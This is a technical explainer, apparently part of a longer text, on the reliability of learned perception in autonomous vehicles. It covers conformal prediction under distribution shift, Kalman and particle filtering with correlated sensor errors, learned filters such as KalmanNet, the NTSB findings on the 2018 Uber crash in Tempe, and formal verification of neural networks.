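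Reweighting the calibration data requires engineers to know the ratio of each input's probability in deployment to its probability in calibration, which is difficult for camera images. It also assumes that errors for a given kind of input stay the same. Reweighting for more night driving would not help if pedestrians began to react differently to the same scene. And if the calibration data included no fog, reweighting could not account for errors in fog.

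Robust conformal prediction instead assumes a limit on how far the distribution of scores can shift. One measure of the shift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.03, coverage can fall by at most 3 percentage points, so calibrating at 98% guarantees 95%. If the distance could be 0.05 or more, even a bound calibrated close to 100% would not guarantee 95%. The survey describes a similar calculation for a broad family of distances, and reports that the regions become very large or infinite when the permitted shift is large. The guarantee depends on the assumed limit being correct, and calibration data alone cannot establish that limit for unrecorded conditions. An opponent who chooses the inputs can also shift the distribution on purpose.

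Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, apply a worst-case bound to a car and a pedestrian who react to each other. They assume a limit κ on how far the pedestrian's path can move for each metre by which the car changes its safety radius. If the current radius is r and recalibration gives q, the next radius r′ must satisfy

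r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

With r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.5, the smallest solution is 1.2 metres. The car therefore shrinks its radius from 2 metres to 1.2 metres instead of 0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.4 metres for any change in the pedestrian's behaviour.

In the simulated crossing, with a coverage target of 90% and 1,000 runs per round, the radius settled near 0.78 and the coverage of whole paths stayed at the target. Methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage fell almost to zero. Recalibrating without the extra margin also gave almost no coverage in the early rounds. These failures were so large partly because the predictor was deliberately designed not to account for the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. In a second test with six drones, every method avoided all collisions, probably because the other drones had learned to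 avoid them.

The safety proof assumes a safe starting radius and a correct κ. Engineers can calculate κ for simulated agents, but a real pedestrian may stop, run or turn back in response to a small change in the car's speed. The proof that the radius converges also requires κ below one third. The drone test used κ = 0.6, so the theorem does not cover the convergence observed there.

### Adaptive conformal inference

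Gibbs and Candès removed the need for assumptions about the shift in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method adjusts the failure probability after each prediction, using

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where δ is the target, γ is a step size, and eₜ is 1 if the bound missed and 0 if it held. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.019 and makes the next bound larger. A success raises δₜ by 0.001, so 19 successes offset one miss.

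Adding up the updates over T predictions shows why the long-run miss rate approaches the target:

δ − (average of eₜ) = (δₜ at the end − δₜ at the start)/(γT).

When δₜ falls below zero, the method gives an infinite bound, which cannot miss. When δₜ rises above 1, it gives an empty region, which always misses. These two responses keep δₜ between −γ and 1 + γ, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. If δₜ starts at 0.05 and γ = 0.02, the average miss rate is within about 5 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and within 0.5 points after 10,000, for any sequence of data.

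The method controls the long-run average error rate, not the risk at a given moment. A system could achieve 95% coverage with useless bounds by making them infinite 19 times out of 20 and empty the other time. More realistically, easy driving makes later bounds smaller. Suppose 450 successes in a row on a clear road raise δₜ from 0.05 to 0.5, so that the bound is only the median of past errors. If the car then enters fog, the method may miss up to 27 times in a row before δₜ falls below zero and the bound becomes infinite. At ten predictions a second, that takes 2.7 seconds. The average rate would still be on target, but the misses would be concentrated in the most dangerous conditions.

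Later versions shorten this delay. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) combines several step sizes and achieves coverage close to the target over shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises how it uses past data after a shift, and keeps the long-run coverage guarantee. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much additional prediction error accumulates when a method must meet that guarantee.

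All these versions can adapt only after the true outcome is known. The error at the end of a 2.5-second pedestrian forecast can't be measured until 2.5 seconds after the forecast is made. By then, a car at 15 m/s has travelled 37.5 metres, well over its stopping distance of 23.6 metres.

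## Recursive Bayesian estimation with learned sensors and filters

A neural network that processes ten camera images a second can give a car ten readings of a pedestrian's distance every second. Recursive Bayesian estimation combines these readings with a model of how the car and the pedestrian move. It keeps one running estimate with its uncertainty and updates both with each reading, so the car never has to reprocess old images. This estimate can be much more accurate than a noisy network's individual readings, but the usual calculation assumes that errors in successive readings are independent, which is often untrue of learned sensors.

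### Predict and update

The state xₜ is the unknown quantity at time t, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and zₜ is the sensor reading at that time. A Bayes filter stores the belief, the probability distribution of the state given all readings so far. It assumes that the next state depends on the past only through the current state, and that, for a given true state, the error in each reading is independent of the errors in earlier ones.

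The predict step moves the belief forward in time by averaging over all the states the pedestrian might have been in:

p(xₜ | z₁…zₜ₋₁) = ∫ p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) p(xₜ₋₁ | z₁…zₜ₋₁) dxₜ₋₁.

The update step applies Bayes' rule, with the prediction as the prior:

p(xₜ | z₁…zₜ) = p(zₜ | xₜ) p(xₜ | z₁…zₜ₋₁) / p(zₜ | z₁…zₜ₋₁).

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first factor on the right would normally be p(zₜ | xₜ, z₁…zₜ₋₁), but the independence assumption removes the earlier readings.

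In the roadside example described earlier, one detection raised the probability that a shape was a pedestrian from 10% to two thirds. If the detector's errors are independent, a second detection raises it to 97%. But if a post that triggers the detector once will trigger it in every image, the second detection adds no information and the probability should stay at two thirds.

### The Kalman filter

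The integral in the predict step is usually impossible to calculate exactly. The main exception is a system in which motion and measurement are linear and all the errors follow normal distributions. The belief then stays normal, and the filter only has to store its mean and variance. Rudolf Kalman published this solution in 1960.

Suppose the car estimates that the pedestrian is 40 metres away, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, so the variance is 4. In the next 0.1 seconds the car travels 1.5 metres at 15 m/s, which reduces the expected distance to 38.5 metres. The pedestrian may also have moved, so the engineers add a process variance of 0.25, which gives a predicted variance of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25.

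The network now reports 36.5 metres, with an error variance of 9. The difference between the reading and the prediction, called the innovation, is −2 metres. Its variance is 4.25 + 9 = 13.25, because both the prediction and the reading can be wrong. The Kalman gain K is the share of the innovation that the filter adds to its prediction:

K = 4.25/13.25 = 0.32,

new mean = 38.5 + 0.32 × (−2) ≈ 37.9 metres,

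new variance = (1 − 0.32) × 4.25 ≈ 2.9.

The new standard deviation is 1.7 metres, smaller than the prediction's 2.1 or the network's 3. The result is the same as weighting each source by one over its variance, as in the credible interval for the network's average error.

A state with several components, such as distance and speed, requires matrices. F describes how the state changes in one step, H selects what the sensor measures, and P, Q and R are the covariances of the estimate, the process noise and the measurement noise. A minus sign marks predicted values:

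x̂⁻ = Fx̂ and P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q,

S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R and K = P⁻HᵀS⁻¹,

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − Hx̂⁻) and P = (I − KH)P⁻.

The off-diagonal entries of P link the components, so the filter can estimate a pedestrian's speed from distance readings alone.

The Kalman filter has the smallest possible mean squared error if the model is linear and the noise is normal, independent over time and of known covariance. Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recursive KalmanNet* that it remains the best linear estimator even if the noise is not normal. The independence and the known covariance matter more. Neither S nor P depends on the readings, so if every frame has the variances in the example, the stated standard deviation settles at about 1.2 metres whether the network's reports are excellent or badly wrong.

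### Extended, unscented and particle filters

Most real sensors are nonlinear. Through the lens described earlier, an adult 1.7 metres tall at distance d fills 1,700/d pixels, so image height changes faster with distance at close range. An extended Kalman filter replaces this curve with its tangent at the current estimate, then uses the ordinary Kalman filter equations. This requires the model's derivatives, and the approximation gets worse as the curve bends more sharply or the estimate becomes less certain.

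An unscented Kalman filter leaves the nonlinear function unchanged and approximates the belief with sample points. For a state with n components, it chooses 2n + 1 points, passes each through the function, and calculates a weighted mean and covariance from the results. It needs no derivatives, so engineers can use it with a lookup table or other software they cannot differentiate.

Suppose the belief about distance has a mean of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres. The extended filter predicts an image height of 1,700/30 = 56.7 pixels. *Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026) uses settings that give the middle point no weight and place the other two at 25 and 35 metres. Those two points give heights of 68 and 48.6 pixels, which average 58.3. The true average is about 58.4, ignoring impossibly small distances. The extended filter's error of 1.7 pixels corresponds to almost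 a metre of distance.

Both filters still summarise the belief as a single bell curve. A particle filter represents it with hundreds or thousands of possible states, called particles. It moves each particle according to the motion model plus random noise, weights it by how well it explains the new reading, and then resamples so that likely particles multiply and unlikely ones disappear. The particles can represent separate possibilities, such as an adult at 30 metres or a child at 21, who would look equally tall. If the two were equally likely, a single bell curve fitted to them would be centred at 25.5 metres, where there is nobody, and a car that used only this mean would calculate that it could stop in time. The particle filter retains the possibility of a child at 21 metres, inside the stopping distance. Its main drawback is that the number of particles needed can grow very quickly with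 the number of state components.

### Consistency checks

A filter is consistent if its actual errors match its stated covariance. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) compares the two directly. For an estimation error e = x − x̂,

NEES = eᵀP⁻¹e.

The normalised innovation squared (NIS) makes the same comparison for the innovation ν = z − Hx̂⁻:

NIS = νᵀS⁻¹ν.

With one state component, NIS and NEES are each a squared error divided by its stated variance. In the example, NIS is (−2)²/13.25 = 0.3. If lidar shows that the pedestrian was at 36 metres, the estimate was about 1.9 metres too high and NEES is 1.86²/2.89 = 1.2.

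NEES requires the true state, so engineers can compute it only in simulation or in tests with a reference instrument. NIS needs only the readings and predictions, so a car can compute it on the road.

If the filter's assumptions hold, both measures follow a chi-squared distribution, which describes a sum of squared standard normal variables. The expected value of NEES is the number of state components, and that of NIS is the number of quantities measured. A single value is weak evidence because it varies widely even when the filter is correct. With one component, 95% of values fall below 3.84, but the average over 100 independent runs should lie between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of tests. Higher averages indicate overconfidence and lower ones excessive caution. For three components and 300 runs, Ko and Shafieezadeh give a 99% range of 2.65 to 3.38. Errors within one run are related, so engineers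 average NEES over separate runs. A correct filter's innovations are independent over time, so engineers can average NIS over a single drive.

Many filters also use NIS as a gate, discarding any reading whose NIS is too high. This removes outliers, although an attacker can send false readings that stay just below the limit. The gate also depends on the stated noise. *FusionCore* (2026) examines five recordings in which a satellite positioning receiver reported a standard deviation of 3 metres. That figure implies that 95% of horizontal errors are below about 7.3 metres, but the measured 95th percentiles ranged from 9.7 to 46.6 metres. When the stated figure was too small, a filter that used it discarded valid readings and had to estimate its position from motion alone. FusionCore instead increases the assumed noise when recent innovations are larger than expected.

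### Ten frames with one shared error

The most serious danger with a learned sensor is that it repeats its mistakes. Suppose a car and a pedestrian are both stationary, and ten frames each give a distance with a standard deviation of 3 metres. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 3/√10 = 0.95 metres. If all ten frames share one error, the average is exactly as wrong as each frame, and its standard deviation is still 3 metres. For a correlation ρ between every pair of errors, the variance of the average of n frames is

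σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With ρ = 0.5, ten frames give a standard deviation of 2.2 metres, and even a thousand give 2.1.

In the running example, a collision requires an overestimate of more than 6.4 metres. The reported standard deviation of 0.95 metres implies a probability of about one in 100 billion, but if the actual standard deviation is 3 metres, such an overestimate happens about once in 60 cases. The average NEES would then be 10 instead of 1.

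A wrong assumption about a person's height is one source of error shared across frames. *Pedestrian Tracking with Monocular Camera using Unconstrained 3D Motion Model* (2024) describes an unscented filter that assumes average body proportions, because one camera cannot determine distance without such an assumption. An unusually short pedestrian would therefore appear too far away in every frame.

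The problem also appears in real data. *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) used a network to estimate a car's own motion from camera images and found its errors "highly correlated between adjacent times". A standard Kalman filter performed poorly when its covariances came from ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which treats each output separately. Training the covariances through the filter worked better because it made them larger for readings whose errors persisted. Explicitly modelling the correlation in the filter improved the results for every method of estimating covariance.

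Missed detections also persist. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a dark, distant car that a lidar detector missed for three steps in a row and then found again. The tracker had assigned a 99.9% probability to the car's existence. Three misses reduce that probability to 11% if the detector misses 5% of objects independently at each step, but only to 87.5% if misses tend to persist. A tracker that assumes independence could therefore drop a real car, and a planner could then steer into its path.

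Delay creates another kind of shared error. In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026), a drone's camera-based estimate of vertical speed lagged behind motion capture by about 0.49 seconds. Correcting the lag afterwards removed 91% of the error's variance. The delay happened to make the drone too cautious, so it sometimes rose and tried again, but this caused no failed landings. In the running example, a distance estimate 0.49 seconds old would be 7.4 metres too long, more than the 6.4 metres to spare.

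NIS can miss a shared error because it compares readings with predictions based on similar readings. If every reading is 3 metres too long, the readings agree with one another and the innovations are small. Some adaptive filters, including one in *A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation* (Versano and Klein, 2026), estimate the measurement noise from recent innovations. With a constant shared error, such a filter would reduce its noise estimate and become even more overconfident.

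The gate can then exclude the only accurate sensor. Suppose the pedestrian is 30 metres away, but ten frames with a shared error have shifted the filter's estimate to 33 metres, with a calculated standard deviation of 0.95 metres. An accurate radar with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres reports 30 metres. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) is 9/(0.90 + 0.09) = 9.1, above the 99% limit of 6.6, so the filter discards the correct reading. With the proper standard deviation of 3 metres, NIS would be 1.0 and the radar reading would correct almost the whole error.

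### Remedies for correlated errors

The simplest remedy is to increase the assumed measurement variance, but no fixed increase is right for every length of time. Raising the variance from 9 to 90 would give the correct uncertainty after ten identical errors. But the standard deviation after the first frame would then be 9.5 metres instead of 3, and after 20 frames it would be 2.1 metres, making the filter overconfident again.

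*Towards Consistent Batch State Estimation Using a Time-Correlated Measurement Noise Model* (2023), a study of robot trajectories, lists two methods that model the correlation directly. One subtracts part of the previous reading from the current one to cancel the error they share, but if the whole error is constant, the difference gives only the change in distance. The other adds the persistent error to the state, so that the filter estimates it too. The paper's own method learns the correlations from data and applies them to a whole recorded trajectory at once.

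With the error added to the state, the filter estimates a distance d and a bias b, while the network reports d + b plus independent noise. Suppose the bias has a variance of 8 and the noise a variance of 1. After ten frames, the variance of the distance is 8 + 1/10 = 8.1 (a standard deviation of 2.8 metres), because more frames reduce only the noise. Another sensor can separate the bias from the distance. *Adaptive Relative Pose Estimation Framework with Dual Noise Tuning* (2025) combines a camera with lidar and treats the lidar's depth bias as a slowly changing part of the state, which improved its rotation estimates in simulation.

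The car's movement can reveal the bias in some cases. If the network mistakes a child 21 metres away for an adult, it estimates the distance as 30 metres. After the car drives 5 metres closer, the child is 16 metres away, but the estimate is 23. The estimate has fallen by 7 metres instead of 5, which is evidence that the assumed height is wrong. A filter that also estimates the pedestrian's speed might instead attribute the extra 2 metres to the child running towards the car, so the evidence is clearest for someone standing still.

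To handle missed detections, Motro and Ghosh give each tracked object an additional state, "detectable" or "not detectable", which can change from one step to the next. This improved vehicle tracking with all three detectors they tested. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested a simulated car with random periods of missed detection whose average length ranged up to 10 seconds.

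Two readings from the same frame can also share an error. *S3KF* (2026) calculates a person's height from their angular size and a lidar distance, then gives both the height and the distance to its filter, so an error in the distance affects both. The filter's covariance matrix includes the correlation between them, which prevents the filter from counting the same information twice.

### Networks that supply their own variance

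Engineers can replace the fixed measurement variance of 9 with one that the network predicts for each image, as a two-output network does. This makes the filter rely less on the camera in rain, but a variance that is too small can make the camera worse than useless. If the network states a variance of 1 when the true value is 9, the gain in the running example rises to 4.25/5.25 = 0.81. Joseph's formula gives the true variance for any gain, including a badly chosen one:

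(1 − K)² × 4.25 + K² × 9 ≈ 6.1.

The filter reports a standard deviation of 0.9 metres, but the real one is 2.5. Ignoring the camera would have left it at 2.1.

In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) study a network that finds points on the runway in camera images for aircraft landing. Overconfident covariances would make an extended Kalman filter give unreliable readings too much weight. To address this, they leave the trained network unchanged, add outputs that predict a covariance for each point, and rescale those covariances on separate images that represent the intended operating conditions. A Student's t distribution, which allows for more large errors than a normal one, matched the actual errors best, but they also provide a normal version because many filters need an ordinary covariance.

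*MAC-I²* (2026) reports that learned covariances for motion sensors also tend to be overconfident on new recordings. Its remedy is to train the network on one part of the training data, then use the rest to adjust only the parts of the network that produce the covariance. Both corrections help set the right variance for each reading, but they don't make successive errors independent, so a filter can still be overconfident after ten images even if the variance for each image is perfectly calibrated.

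### Filters with learned parts

KalmanNet, which Revach and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the Kalman filter's predict and update steps but computes the gain with a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs. Training minimises the squared error of the state estimates on recorded examples. The designer does not need to know the noise covariances, and the network can partly compensate for a wrong motion model. But the original KalmanNet produces no covariance, so a planner has no measure of whether an estimate is accurate to 1 metre or 5.

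Later versions of KalmanNet restored the covariance estimate. Split-KalmanNet used two networks to estimate covariances, but could produce an invalid matrix, such as one that implied a negative variance. Cholesky-KalmanNet learns a triangular matrix L and uses LLᵀ as the covariance. This rules out negative variances, but the estimated covariance can still be much too small.

Mortada and colleagues at the navigation company Exail designed Recursive KalmanNet to correct this. One network outputs the gain, and another estimates how much noise enters the covariance at each step. Joseph's formula combines that noise with the uncertainty from the previous step. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood, as for the two-output network.

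A simulation compared Recursive KalmanNet with Cholesky-KalmanNet at tracking an object that moved along a line at nearly constant speed. The filters received only noisy positions, with noise drawn from a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution. The average normalized estimation error squared (NEES) measured how well each filter's stated uncertainty matched its actual errors. It should be 2 here because the state consists of position and speed. Over 1,000 test runs at each of five noise levels, Cholesky-KalmanNet scored between 3.2 and 27, while Recursive KalmanNet stayed between 1.9 and 2.2. A score of 27 means that typical errors were almost four times as large as the filter stated.

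The two learned filters had almost the same accuracy at the highest noise level, where Cholesky-KalmanNet scored 21, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between them. Mortada and colleagues attribute the high scores to a training loss that gave 95% of its weight to accuracy and 5% to the covariance.

An ordinary Kalman filter given only the average noise variance also scored 2.0 at every level. Recursive KalmanNet's advantage over this filter was accuracy, with a mean squared error about a fifth lower at four of the five noise levels. The noise was independent from step to step, and the test data came from the same simulation as the training data, so the experiment does not show how Recursive KalmanNet would handle persistent camera errors.

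Ko and Shafieezadeh, who developed Cholesky-KalmanNet, later built Unscented KalmanNet. It begins training as an ordinary unscented filter and learns limited corrections. One network adjusts the noise covariances, keeping each variance between 0.1 and 50 times its starting value, and another makes a bounded change to the gain. They tested it on 11 indoor flights of a racing drone, each about 27 seconds long, each time training on ten flights and testing on the other. The table gives averages over the 11 tests, with NEES divided by the number of state components so its ideal value is 1.

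| Filter | Position error | Normalised NEES | Coverage of 95% regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscented Kalman filter | 0.55 m | 20.3 | 2.8% |
| KalmanNet | 0.51 m | None | None |
| Bayesian KalmanNet | 0.48 m | 3.3 | 53.9% |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 0.43 m | 1.8 | 91.2% |

Unscented KalmanNet was the most accurate and came closest to the proper values, but it was still somewhat overconfident. The ordinary filter scored very poorly partly because of the test design. All the filters predicted the drone's motion from its accelerometer, and their only measurement was a velocity calculated from the same accelerometer. Ko and Shafieezadeh acknowledge that the errors may be correlated over time and shared between prediction and measurement, which the basic filter does not model. An engineer would normally add an independent sensor or at least use a larger noise covariance, so a well-tuned conventional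 filter might have done much better. The result still suggests that learned covariances can partly compensate for this correlation when the test flights resemble the training flights.

Their simulated radar test shows a weakness of learning the gain without such limits. The radar occasionally produced large false readings, called glint. On clean readings, the average position error was 53 metres for KalmanNet, 74 for Unscented KalmanNet and 90 for the unscented filter. During glint, it was 355 metres for KalmanNet, 93 for Unscented KalmanNet and 115 for the unscented filter. KalmanNet's error during glint was almost the same as that of the unfiltered radar readings. It had learned to follow the radar closely, which was right most of the time.

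Versano and Klein leave even the gain equation unchanged. Their networks, trained on simulated data, predict only the noise covariances of the motion and positioning sensors. On 160 minutes of real recordings from three kinds of ground vehicle, the filter's position error was 12.7% lower than a conventional adaptive filter's. The simulated positioning noise had standard deviations of 1.5 to 3 metres, far smaller than the worst errors in the FusionCore recordings, so the networks might not recognise errors that large.

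For safety-critical use, limited learned corrections to a standard filter seem preferable to a freely learned gain. Engineers can compare the corrected filter with the original, and bounds on the corrections make the filter's worst-case behaviour easier to analyse. They still have to check NEES on new recordings, because the learned covariances depend on the training data.

### Recursive updating of network weights

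The same equations can update the weights of a neural network. The weights become the state, each labelled example becomes a measurement, and an extended Kalman filter uses the derivative of the network's output with respect to each weight. Process noise lets the weights change over time, so older examples gradually count for less. Some runtime monitors use a similar recursion to track the probability that a model is still reliable.

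Suppose a single weight w multiplies the network's distance, with a prior mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.1. The network outputs 30 metres and lidar gives 33, with a noise variance of 1. The derivative of the corrected distance with respect to w is 30, so the innovation variance is 30² × 0.01 + 1 = 10 and the gain is 0.01 × 30/10 = 0.03. The 3-metre innovation raises the mean of w to 1.09, and the standard deviation of w falls to 0.03. If the network then outputs 20 metres, the corrected estimate is 21.8 metres, with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.6.

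A network with a million weights would need a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, so practical methods update only the last layer or ignore most of the correlations between weights. Correlated images are a problem here too, because ten nearly identical frames of one unusual pedestrian would count as ten independent examples and could shift the weights too far.

### The crash in Tempe

Every filter depends on carrying information from one reading to the next. The software in the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe in 2018 repeatedly failed to do this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The woman was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane section of road at night, away from any crosswalk,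 and the car was travelling at about 20 m/s.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
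| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in time, but whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

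Losing even a second or two of history matters because speed is hard to estimate from a few positions. Suppose a sensor gives a position every 0.1 seconds, with independent errors of 0.5 metres. Fitting a straight line to four readings gives a speed with a standard deviation of 2.2 m/s, which is more than ordinary walking pace. With two seconds of readings, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 m/s. A Bayes filter could treat the object's class as another uncertain part of the state, with probabilities for pedestrian, bicycle and vehicle. A new classification would then change those probabilities without erasing the person's measured movement across the road.

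When the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres, and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber also designed the software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. The software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car struck her at 39 mph.

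The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all three to a weak safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two people to one.

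Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, kept Volvo's braking system active and restored the second operator. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. The simulation included several changes at once, so it does not show whether keeping her tracking history alone would have prevented the crash.

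## Proving properties of a neural network over all inputs in a set

Tests, conformal bounds and filters estimate how often a learned component errs, or by how much. Formal verification aims at a mathematical proof, usually found by computer, that a precisely stated property always holds. For a network f, the property usually has the form

f(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ X,

where X is a set of inputs and S a set of safe outputs. Suppose a small network sets a car's braking force from its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. An engineer might require full braking at every speed from 14 to 16 m/s and every distance from 10 to 20 metres. X then contains infinitely many inputs, and even a million successful tests would leave gaps between them.

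A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It normally supports "false" with a counterexample, an input in X with an unsafe output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Neither quality is much use alone, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "true" would be complete. Soundness matters more for safety, because a wrong "true" can lead engineers to deploy an unsafe network, while an "unknown" only leaves them with more work to do.

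### Intervals, linear bounds and branching

Most verifiable networks are built from a simple function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At most one of the two terms can be positive, so the output is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and its true range is 0 to 1.

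Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each operation in the network in turn. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but twice as wide as necessary, because the method does not account for both terms depending on the same inputs. If the safe limit were 1.5, the verifier would have to return "unknown".

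Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. Writing z for x₁ − x₂, the output is at most

(z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1,

because the z terms cancel. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. A slope of 0 gives a lower limit of 0 here, so the relaxation finds the exact range. In larger networks the best slopes are not obvious, and some verifiers tune them by gradient ascent.

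The relaxation cannot prove a slightly harder property of the same network, that the output never exceeds x₁ + x₂. When both inputs are 0, the output is 0 but the relaxed bound is 1, so the verifier cannot rule out a violation. Branch and bound can prove the property by splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is larger, the second ReLU is zero and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is 2x₂ less than x₁ + x₂. If x₂ is larger, the output is 2x₁ less than x₁ + x₂. Neither difference can be negative, so the property holds. The same split also tightens the plain interval bounds, to 0 to 1 in each half.

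Each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of these by computing a quick bound for each case and splitting the case only if the bound fails to prove the property. They also search for counterexamples first, since a single one disproves the property. But the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on every instance.

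### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The field's standard test comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to choose its turn advisories. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. Engineers can state properties directly in terms of these inputs. For example, one property requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

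In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which checked ten such properties. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers have now solved all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each, many in a few seconds. They proved that the property holds in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47.

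The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led at the University of Illinois, came first. It proved the property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182, for a total of 3,164 solved and 209 (6%) unsolved. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108 solved. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, solved 2,679. α,β-CROWN also solved all 245 problems in a second track.

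| Benchmark | Weights | Proved | Counterexample | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

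The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 24 benchmarks. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier solved every problem for a network with 138 million weights, though some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed on 77 problems for transformers about two thousand times smaller, whose internal operations are harder to bound with straight lines. The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging for driving, because no verifier proved that any sign would keep its label.

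A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation, using the same software library as α,β-CROWN but without branching. It solved 1,551 problems, fewer than half as many as α,β-CROWN, although it also ran without a graphics processor.

These shares don't measure success on networks in general, because competitors proposed many of the benchmarks themselves and often removed problems that were too easy. The right answers also aren't all known, so the organisers accept a "true" unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported "true" for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers had already removed those for which a strong search found a counterexample, so a wrong answer could easily go unnoticed. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong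 or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. As a remedy, Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of requiring every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

Most verifiers model the network as computing with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. The 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations also affects the result, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

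Rounding can break a property that has been proved in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(1 + |x|), a common activation function that never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

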